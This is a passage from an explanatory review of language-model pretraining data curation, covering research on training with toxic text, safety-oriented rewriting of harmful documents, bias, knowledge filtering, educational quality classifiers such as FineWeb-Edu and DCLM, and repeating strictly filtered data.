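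The 4chan text made the unsteered model more toxic, but with steering, the models trained on it were less toxic than the clean model. On ToxiGen, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering, and the weak steering did much less damage to its predictions. Among the steered models, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then began to rise but stayed below the clean model's.

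The advantage is less clear between models that lost about the same amount of predictive ability. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. The 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The results may differ because the researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen sentences. Strong steering also harmed the 10% model's predictions more, raising its perplexity on ordinary text by more than 80%, compared with about a third for the clean model. The best evidence for adding toxic text therefore comes from weak steering.

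Most developers shape a model's behaviour through post-training rather than steering, so the results for two common post-training methods matter at least as much. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the 10% model was only slightly less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean one (37.6 against 39.3). After direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers labelled to show which one people or another model preferred, the 10% model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and the clean one 38.9. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the scores were 13.0 and 29.7. The two models' losses were nearly equal after DPO, so the lower toxicity had very little downside.

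The team also attacked the models with automatically generated strings designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model. With only 200 requests, this gap between the models could easily be due to chance.

Adding 4chan text barely changed general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so little can be learned from models this weak about how toxic text affects knowledge. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%.

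The experiment also lacks a control for the kind of text the researchers added. Posts from 4chan are toxic, but they are also informal conversation, which C4 contains less of, and including them also increased the total amount of training text. Adding the same number of posts from a friendly forum would have shown how much of the benefit came from toxicity.

4chan is also a poor stand-in for what toxicity filters remove from the web. Some of what they remove is harmless pages by and about particular groups, and restoring those pages could have quite different effects from adding posts by anonymous trolls. The 10% result comes from one small model and one forum, and Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment.

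### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Developers may not need to train a model on raw abuse to teach it about harmful behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus whose documents a classifier had rated for risk from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite documents rated 1 to 3 to explain the dangers. They turned documents rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons in the style of educational web pages.

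They also marked unsafe passages with a special tag, inserted at about 5% of the positions in the text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. As in the steering experiment, a model has to learn what harmful text looks like before anyone can use that knowledge to keep it from producing such text.

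The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests as the researchers added each measure. They tested the models after safety training followed by training on school mathematics problems. This extra training often weakens a model's refusals, even though the problems are harmless.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
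| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With tags and the search procedure added | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This partly supports Li and colleagues, but the rest of the table is evidence against the idea that developers need to keep raw toxic text. Even before post-training, the full method reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 44% to 11%, whereas adding 4chan text had made the pretrained model more toxic. But one study measured compliance and the other measured toxicity, and a model can politely comply with a dangerous request or refuse one with an insult.

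Rewriting can also conflict with accuracy and objectivity. In one published example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent tells a child that some people did hurtful things because of racism. Its opening leaves out the place, the date and the souvenirs. Almost everyone would accept the moral, but a model trained on many such rewrites could learn less history and more about how its developers want people to feel about it.

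In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens of text, over 20 times as much as in the 4chan experiment. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, starting at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining, and the models that started the other material at 20% or 60% were the safest. With the search procedure that avoids the tag, starting that material at the beginning worked best.

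Average benchmark scores were similar, between 35.6% and 37.2%, but on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, while the one trained on rewritten material from the start scored 12.7%. Sam and colleagues did not isolate the reason. The safe-only corpus may have lacked useful facts, or the rewritten dialogues may have given the other model more practice with questions and answers.

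In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give some independent support for teaching models about harm during pretraining. They took a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens of different kinds. One kind combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with criticism of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, the copy trained on this text refused harmful requests no more often than a copy trained on ordinary web pages. But when both copies were then trained with DPO on general preference data, the first copy's refusal rate fell by 24 percentage points, compared with 32 for the web-page copy.

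This protection depended on the model seeing the text at the end of pretraining. It nearly disappeared when the added text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training, so a commercial developer who trains on trillions of tokens would need far more of it. The text contained both harmful scenarios and criticism, so the result doesn't show which of them provided the protection.

### Toxic sentences and stereotypes

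The clearest evidence for removing toxic text concerns bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) studied a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in its corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model without those sentences and another without an equal number of harmless ones. They gave both models pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one contradicting the stereotype, and counted how often each model assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical one.

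Removing the toxic sentences clearly lowered this measure of bias and slightly reduced the model's command of grammar and basic facts. Removing harmless sentences reduced ability by about the same amount but did not lower bias as much, so the content of the removed sentences evidently made a difference. This control matters because more capable models in the study tended to show more bias (a correlation of 0.83 among the small models), and almost any damage to a model might therefore make it look fairer. The 4chan experiment would have benefited from a similar control.

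The two results are compatible, since both suggest that toxic text makes a model worse before post-training. Trhlik and colleagues did not check whether the model without toxic sentences was harder to correct afterwards. Their model fills in missing words instead of writing text, so they could measure its preference for stereotypes but not how it would talk to people. They recommend using such models to explore ideas with little computing, about 30 hours on one graphics processor, before testing the ideas on larger models.

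They also tried having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewrites introduced the larger model's own biases or because a polite version of a hostile sentence often contains the same stereotype. Maini and colleagues got better results with rewrites that added an explanation of what was wrong, although they measured compliance with harmful requests instead of bias.

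*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a different rewriting method that greatly reduced the toxicity of models' output with little effect on their performance in other tasks. However, it made their text slightly worse, and the paper warns that stronger settings can make writing more uniform and weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. Rewriting can therefore preserve the topics in a corpus while reducing its stylistic diversity.

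### Knowledge and tendencies

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that harmful pretraining data has sometimes made the finished system safer and sometimes less safe. A possible explanation comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about a specialist area of biology that could be misused. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens, and the stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

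In this case, the filtered models showed little knowledge of the subject and did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated benchmarks. Even 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject did not fully supply the missing knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed much sooner. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

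O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, and the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that the effect of filtering depends on what it is meant to prevent. Specialist knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out. Tendencies such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. A model can learn to write hostile sentences from ordinary words and a few examples in a prompt, so removing toxic documents makes the behaviour less common but not impossible.

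The researchers call this speculation, and none of these studies removed both kinds of text from the same corpus and compared the results. The models in the biology experiment were several times larger than those in the toxicity experiments and had no instruction training to turn them into chatbots. Multiple-choice questions about biology also measure success much more clearly than a toxicity score does.

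An experiment with medical text supports part of the explanation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the largest ones to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without individual medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly refused any ordinary questions, even though a model that knew no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising health questions. The model trained without whole medical documents did badly, refusing many ordinary questions too.

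Rathi and Radford think the first model succeeded because it only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because a sentence like "people like you don't belong here" contains no unusual words, and a model has to recognise what the words mean together. The medical models had a similar weakness within the subject filtered from their training data, since probes on them were poor at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

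If the distinction between specialist knowledge and general ability is right, toxicity filters may remove the wrong thing. The meaning of a coded insult is specialist knowledge that a model might learn from only a few pages, and a strict filter could remove all of them. The model would still learn the general ability to be hostile, because it can do so from so much other text. It could then still insult people but would be worse at noticing insults from others, which matters if a developer wants to use it for moderation. Keeping those pages with a warning tag or an explanation would preserve the knowledge.

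## Filters that favour educational text

The two best-known open quality filters keep text that resembles teaching material and remove around 90% of the text they score, whereas a toxicity filter removes only the small part of the web that a developer doesn't want. Both quality filters date from 2024, but researchers and developers still build on them in 2026. They raise benchmark scores and change which subjects and kinds of writing a corpus contains.

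### How the two filters work

The first filter produced FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb corpus. Its developers had Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading billions of pages this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to predict the grades. They ran it on the whole corpus and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This filter defines quality by a written prompt and how Llama 3 70B applied it, without using a reference corpus.

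The filter for DCLM-Baseline uses a reference corpus, as GPT-3's did, but the DataComp-LM team replaced Wikipedia and books with two newer sources. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other was popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A fastText classifier compares the words and pairs of adjacent words on each page with those in the reference corpus, so pages that read like clear answers to questions score well. The developers kept the top-scoring tenth of pages.

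Both filters improve benchmark results. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on text from the same cleaned and deduplicated pool of 200 billion tokens. Models trained on random pages averaged 51.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 54.2% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier's top pages and 55.1% for the DCLM classifier's. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier averaged 45.8%, almost the same as one trained on 60 billion random tokens (45.7%).

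The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (October 2026) still uses the pair to illustrate two ways of defining quality, by a reference corpus or by a language model's grades. Some newer corpora divide the web by subject before filtering it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that started from 245 billion raw web pages, which its developers sorted into domains such as mathematics and code. Each domain had its own filters, and some also had their own quality classifiers. The report estimates that the usual rule-based filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the science, code and mathematics domains, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

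### Changes in subject and format

To find out what the two 2024 filters select, Wettig and colleagues had a large language model sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article or user review. They trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels and used them to label the whole pool. They then selected the 30 billion tokens that each filter ranked highest. The table shows the shares of some categories before and after filtering.

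| Topic or format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
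| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Because each filter kept 15% of the pool, these shares can be converted into keep rates. The FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 58% of the text on science and technology but only 3% of the text on entertainment, while the DCLM filter kept 31% and 16% respectively. The filters also differ on whole genres, with one nearly tripling creative writing's share and the other reducing it by about a third.

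Some of the losses affect particular people more than others. The FineWeb-Edu filter removes almost all pages where individuals describe themselves, and FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of African American Language of the corpora that *Data Caricatures* examined. A filter designed to find educational pages inevitably removes a lot of conversation and personal writing. This is a fault only if the model has to understand such writing.

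Wettig and colleagues asked how much of each filter's benefit came from these shifts alone. They kept the new proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each combination. This gave 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. Most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's benefit on benchmarks therefore comes from selecting certain subjects and genres. The DCLM classifier does more to pick out the pages within a subject that are most useful for these benchmarks.

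The random selection also worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text much less than the filter did. Perplexity on held-out pages from the original pool was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered data, 14.7 for the one trained on the FineWeb-Edu filter's choices, and 12.9 for the one trained on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as those choices. A developer could therefore get most of the benchmark gain with about 30% of the increase in perplexity.

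The researchers then searched for the mixture of topics and formats that would most improve scores on two popular benchmarks. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression to predict how other mixtures would score. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the best predicted mixture had over six times the usual share of science and technology and of academic writing, and hardly any sport. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by asking which continuation of a situation is most plausible. For that benchmark, the best predicted mixture had half the usual share of science and technology, nearly three times as much about homes and hobbies, and almost six times as many tutorials. It also had 2.5 times the usual share of adult content. That increase may be noise, since the regression was fitted to results from very small models, but a developer who looked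 only at the predicted score would accept the mixture.

The same page about fitting a kitchen shelf can be good or bad training data, depending on the test. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised MMLU scores by 4 points and lowered HellaSwag scores by 1.5. When Wettig and colleagues combined the filter with a data mixture chosen for both tests, HellaSwag rose to 5 points above the unfiltered model and MMLU stayed about the same. The average over nine benchmarks rose to 56.2%.

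### Computer code

A September 2026 paper about a rival method reports a more specific loss. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, argue that the DCLM filter keeps too little text related to programming. Their own method ignores quality and chooses documents that differ from those already chosen. It represents each document as an arrow of length 1 and scores it as

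leverage = Σ z_i² / (s_i + λ)

where z_i is how far the arrow points in direction i, s_i is the share of the already selected text that lies in that direction, and λ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are only two directions, with 95% of the selected text along the first and 5% along the second. Another document along the first scores about 1, while one along the second scores about 20. The program picks the highest scorers, updates the shares and repeats.

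Ma and colleagues trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of web text selected in different ways, then measured how well they predicted computer code. The error, in bits per byte, was 2.56 with their method (which was designed for variety), 2.67 with the DCLM filter and 2.73 with random pages. The DCLM filter therefore improved code prediction compared with no filter, but less than their method did. Wettig and colleagues found that the DCLM filter roughly doubled the share of text about software development. Ma and colleagues inferred a shortage of code partly from the prediction errors and, after further investigation, concluded that open-source quality scorers commonly select too little of the available code.

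They call the problem a collapse in diversity, which is stronger than their measurements support. The DCLM filter's selection was slightly more varied than a random sample on all seven diversity measures they calculated. For example, the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct components in a collection, was 168 for random pages, 179 for the DCLM filter and 204 for their method. However, the filter kept 40% of the pages in this test, and keeping only the top tenth, as is usual, could give a different result.

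Adding code from another source makes up most of the loss. When 30% of the training text came from a dedicated code collection, the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.10 bits per byte to about 0.01. Most losses are harder to make up, because developers have no public archive of, say, personal web pages or hobby forums to add. On seven language benchmarks, models trained on the variety method's selection averaged 48.9%, which is lower than the 50.2% for the DCLM filter's selection but higher than the 47.7% for random pages.

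### The worst text and the best text

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Nait Saada and colleagues found problems with two natural assumptions about filters that use a reference corpus. The first is that such a filter works by finding web pages like those in the corpus. The second is that developers would train on the corpus itself if they had enough of it. The researchers had already seen that strict filtering could raise a model's scores on school science questions while making it worse at predicting the reference corpus.

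To explain this, they divided one reference corpus into ten equal parts by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to the science questions. The filter had in effect removed some of the kind of text it was meant to select, and the text it kept happened to suit the benchmark.

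They also tested whether more of the reference text would be better. They used a small reference collection to select the top 20% of a web corpus, which gave them a new reference set large enough to train on. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the new set to train a second classifier and kept the top 1% of its choices. A model trained on those reached 53.8%. The new reference set was itself filtered web text rather than edited prose, so the experiment shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped on the benchmark, but not that filtered web pages are better than an unlimited supply of good books.

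A third experiment tested whether the classifier's ranking measures quality. Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if one collection is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict even the dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one does, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they deliberately degraded text by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's ranking. Pages with middling scores made the best training text by this standard, because models trained on them predicted both the top 5% and the bottom 30% better than models trained on those groups themselves.

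They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text on a large scale, not by finding a tiny perfect subset. Removing junk probably explains much of the benefit of a mild cut. But in their results, scores on the science questions usually kept improving well after the filter must have removed the worst pages. Their other explanation, that the filter brings the training data closer to the benchmark, fits strict cuts better.

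A classifier can also learn incidental features of its examples. One of the reference collections, OpenOrca, contains shorter documents than the web does, and the classifier trained on it gave higher scores to short pages. Changing which documents the researchers took from OpenOrca did not remove this preference. It disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages used as negative examples. Document length is easy to measure, but a preference for American spelling or a cheerful tone could arise in the same way and be much harder to spot.

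### Pushing a proxy too far

In 2021 Gao used Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it to pursue that goal, to explain why overly strict filtering does harm. In the simple version he had in mind, a page's score is the sum of its usefulness and some irrelevant trait, and the two are independent and vary equally. If a page scores 4 points above average, then on average 2 of those points come from usefulness and 2 from the irrelevant trait.

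In this version, however, stricter filtering makes the average page more useful, but only half as fast as the score indicates. That explains disappointing gains, but not why results on several of Gao's tasks got worse. For results to get worse, the selected pages as a group must lack something that scoring each page separately doesn't measure.

His second experiment suggests that, at strict settings, the filter was removing good text that differed from its reference corpus of pages Reddit users had linked to. He trained one classifier to recognise text like that in a collection of books and another to recognise medical abstracts, then counted such pages as he filtered Common Crawl more strictly. The share of book-like pages stayed about level until the filter was discarding 60% of pages, then fell sharply. It should have risen if the filter favoured good writing in general, because junk looks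 nothing like a book. The share of pages like medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. Scores on related tests, one based on passages from novels and the other on medical research, fell somewhat after the matching text became scarcer.

Nait Saada and colleagues saw fewer such declines, probably because most of their reference collections contained questions and answers and most of their tests were science questions. One of their reference collections, made up of mathematical web pages, still produced a drop at the strictest setting. The DataComp-LM team chose its reference corpus by training models on several candidates and comparing their benchmark scores. This makes the filter's score a better predictor of benchmark performance, so a developer can filter more strictly before the two diverge. But benchmark performance is itself a proxy for how useful a model will be to people, and selecting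 data to improve it can make it a less reliable one.

### A separate cutoff for each subject

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QuaDMix*, tried to choose for quality and diversity together. They sorted web pages into 26 subject domains and gave each page three quality scores, two of them from the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. Each domain has its own weights for combining the three. Pages are then ranked only against others in the same domain, from r = 0 for the best to r = 1 for the worst. The number of times a page appears in the training data is

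copies(r) = [2 / (1 + e^(−λ(ω − r)))]^η + ε, if r is at most ω

copies(r) = ε, if r is greater than ω

Here ω is the domain's cutoff, λ controls how quickly the number of copies falls towards the cutoff, η scales the result, and ε gives every page a small chance of inclusion. With λ = 100, ω = 0.05, η = 1 and ε = 0.001, the best page in a domain gets 1.99 copies, meaning it always appears once and has a 99% chance of appearing again. A page exactly at the 5% cutoff gets one copy, and a page just below it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included.

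Liu and colleagues tuned 182 numbers, consisting of three weights and four sampling settings for each of 26 domains. They generated 3,000 random sets of these numbers, trained a tiny model with each, and fitted a regression to predict which settings would give the lowest error on a target collection of text. They then averaged the ten sets with the lowest predicted error among 100,000 candidates and used the result to train models with 530 million parameters. These models' average benchmark score was 39.0%, compared with 32.3% for random pages, 33.6% for a method that only adjusts the mixture of domains, 36.7% for the DCLM filter and 37.4% for FineWeb-Edu's. Using the benchmarks' own training questions as the target raised the average to 39.5%. The paper's headline gain of 7.2 points compares this 39.5% with random selection, and the gain over the best single filter was 2.1 points.

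QuaDMix preserves diversity only as far as it lowers the error on the target, so the search could drop a subject entirely if it didn't help. The researchers also searched only values of ω up to 0.1, which leaves at least nine tenths of every domain with almost no chance of inclusion. Subjects don't have to compete with one another under this rule, but it does little for people who write about a subject in an unusual way. For example, a rural student's article about sport still has to compete with the BBC's match reports, even though it no longer competes with an essay on genetics.

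The standard target was 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, which also supplied part of the DCLM classifier's reference corpus. A developer who uses QuaDMix therefore changes how text is selected but keeps much the same idea of good text. *Meta-rater* describes a similar search over the weights of 25 quality scores, including readability and reasoning. The search raised the average benchmark score to 47.0%, from 45.8% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone. Like QuaDMix, it defines the best weights as those that produce the lowest prediction error on a validation set.

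### Several classifiers and rewritten pages

Nvidia's developers raised a more practical objection, that the 2024 filters leave too little text for a long training run. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines three classifiers. Two predict educational grades given by two different language models, and the third is the DCLM classifier. Each classifier sorts the pages into 20 groups of equal size, and a page keeps the best of its three rankings, so a page that one classifier puts in the top group stays there even if the other two rank it low. The combined top group holds 12.6% of the tokens, although each classifier put only about 5% of documents in its own top group, which suggests that the three often rank different pages highest.

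This simple method makes a corpus more varied without giving up on quality, but only to the extent that the classifiers favour different kinds of text. Two of these three were trained on the same sample of pages with very similar instructions, and none of them favours student newspapers.

Su and colleagues then based each page's final quality label directly on its group's benchmark results. For each group, they took a model with 8 billion parameters that was 70% of the way through training, continued its training on a mixture in which 34% of the text came from that group, and measured its average score on nine tasks. They used these scores to sort the groups into five levels from low to high quality.

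They also used a language model to rewrite 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter while keeping useful information. From the high-quality text, it produced summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. It contains about four times as many unique tokens of real text as DCLM-Baseline.

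The table gives the results for models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The web text made up 73% of each model's training data, and the rest was the same for all the models. RACE is a reading comprehension test.

| Web text | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | RACE | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9% | 30.0% | 70.7% | 38.0% | 53.2% |
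| DCLM-Baseline | 53.4% | 44.1% | 76.3% | 36.5% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 53.0% | 47.7% | 75.9% | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| High-quality part of Nemotron-CC | 59.0% | 55.8% | 76.6% | 36.4% | 60.1% |

The full corpus matched DCLM-Baseline despite keeping far more of the web, which is good evidence that a developer can relax a strict filter without losing benchmark performance. The high-quality part did better, but more than half of its total gain over DCLM-Baseline came from two tests, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Almost half of that part is synthetic questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice. The models may have learned more facts from this material, or they may have become better at answering the kind of question the tests contain.

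Like rewriting toxic text, rewriting a page as educational text keeps its topic but loses its author's style. If a mechanic's misspelled post about a gearbox is turned into a tidy encyclopedia paragraph, a model trained on that paragraph still isn't exposed to the way the mechanic writes.

### Two hundred buckets

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin's Datakit software combined 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. After removing duplicates, the software sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets. The thresholds between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so code isn't judged by the standards of prose. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that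 estimates benchmark performance from each bucket's weight.

This is more flexible than a cutoff. Held points out that some fairly low-quality documents are useful because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy. A low-quality band can keep some weight if the small models perform better with it, and a developer can see exactly how much. But benchmark performance still determines the weights. The team removes documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark, about 13.7 billion tokens in all. This stops a model from memorising the answers, but the regression can still favour text on the same subjects and in the same style as the questions.

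Datakit is also limited by earlier developers' choices, because most of its tokens come from a few large datasets by organisations such as Nvidia and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. If those organisations filtered out a page, changing the bucket weights can't restore it. Datakit's topics come from an unsupervised program that groups documents by similarity. When Wettig and colleagues tried a comparable method, the groups followed a page's topic much more closely than its format. A health bucket could therefore contain both medical journals and patients' forums, and changing its weight would increase or reduce the share of both, unless the quality bands happened to separate them.

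### Choosing the target

Benchmarks, or text that closely resembles them, remain part of how all these methods define quality. Some developers are open about this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Dolma 3, the Olmo project's corpus, as a mixture designed to maximise performance on a diverse set of tasks.

Some such target is mathematically unavoidable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish between reaching the same performance with less data and raising the best performance a model can attain. They argue that if the unfiltered data already matches the target, a filter can at most speed up training, and that it can improve the final result only when the target differs from the data. A quality filter should therefore only speed up training if the goal is a model that predicts the web as it is, but it can do more if the goal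 is high marks on science exams, because exams differ a great deal from the web.

Benchmarks are a reasonable target for many purposes. They take little compute to run, models trained on a corpus full of spam score badly on them, and a model that fails school science questions will probably be bad at many other tasks. But benchmarks underrepresent user reviews and local news, much as they do African American Language, so a search guided by benchmark scores gains little by keeping such text.

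The search methods don't depend on that choice of target. QuaDMix gave different settings when its developers replaced OpenHermes with benchmark questions, and they could also add interviews with AAL speakers or high school newspapers to the target. The regression would then show how many MMLU points are lost for each improvement in predicting those texts, but not how large a loss the improvement would justify.

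## Strict filters, repeated data and no filter at all

Nearly all the methods in the previous section discard most of the web, which becomes a problem for very large models. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion. The model's developers could train on that text several times, or loosen the filter and train once on a larger part of the web.

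A filter's strictness also affects whose writing gets into the corpus. A strict cutoff magnifies any bias in the filter's scores, so a looser one would restore much of the writing by rural students and speakers of African American Language that a strict one removes. If large models perform just as well with a loose filter, developers have little reason to exclude that writing.

### Repeating strictly filtered text

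In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can go through the same text about four times before it learns noticeably less than it would from new text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues tested how far repetition can go when the text is strictly filtered. They compared DCLM-Baseline with the RefinedWeb-style text from which a classifier had selected it. The classifier keeps about a tenth of the text, so ten passes (epochs) through DCLM-Baseline take about as much training as one pass through the unselected text. The ten passes gave a higher average score on 22 benchmarks, across compute budgets that differed by several orders of magnitude.

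The result depended on a setting called weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes text harder to memorise. The table shows scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, all trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. A score of 0 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Passes | Different tokens | Usual weight decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
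| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual weight decay, a model trained on ten passes over the same text scored about 6 points lower than one trained on all-new text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay cut that gap by more than half, and the strict set beat the looser one only with such an adjustment. A developer who repeated data without changing the weight decay could easily conclude that strict filtering had failed.

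When Fang and colleagues reduced the number of different tokens far enough, repeating the strict set gave worse results than one pass through the looser set. They expect the same whenever text is much scarcer than compute. In that case, a couple of passes through the looser set would probably work better.

They also tried setting the number of repeats separately for each document. DCLM-Baseline contains many near-copies, and pages that appear many times were better training text than pages that appear once. Keeping one copy of each page with at least seven duplicates removed over 96% of the documents, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remainder scored 45.8, compared with 44.4 for one trained on a random sample. When distinct text was scarce, the best rule gave higher-scoring pages more copies, up to five.

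A rule like this can make a corpus less representative than a cutoff would, because pages that closely resemble the classifier's examples appear five times and pages that barely pass the filter appear once. The paper warns that repeating or resampling data can amplify bias, but its experiments did not measure this.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, asked the same question about German, which has far less web text than English. They started with 496 million pages from a collection already deduplicated and lightly cleaned. Three classifiers scored the pages for coherence, information and educational quality, and about 5% passed all three. The table gives results for models with 350 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

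| Training text | Different tokens | Passes | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4% |
| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5% |
| Informative pages | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0% |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 3 | 38.6% |
| Pages that passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2% |
| Another team's high-quality selection | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1% |

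The strictest of the three-classifier selections did best, but the milder coherence filter, which kept 61% of the pages, accounted for over 40% of the total improvement. On a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, models trained on pages selected only for coherence scored 38.3%, compared with 36.5% for educational pages and 37.6% for pages that passed all three filters. The last row of the table shows that a small, repeated selection can be worse than random pages if the filter is poor.

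The strictest set kept its advantage when the researchers doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes through the set, and after fine-tuning on example answers. A billion-parameter model pretrained on random pages answered 18% of test prompts correctly, compared with 24% for one pretrained equally long on the strictest set and 31% for one pretrained on it twice as long.

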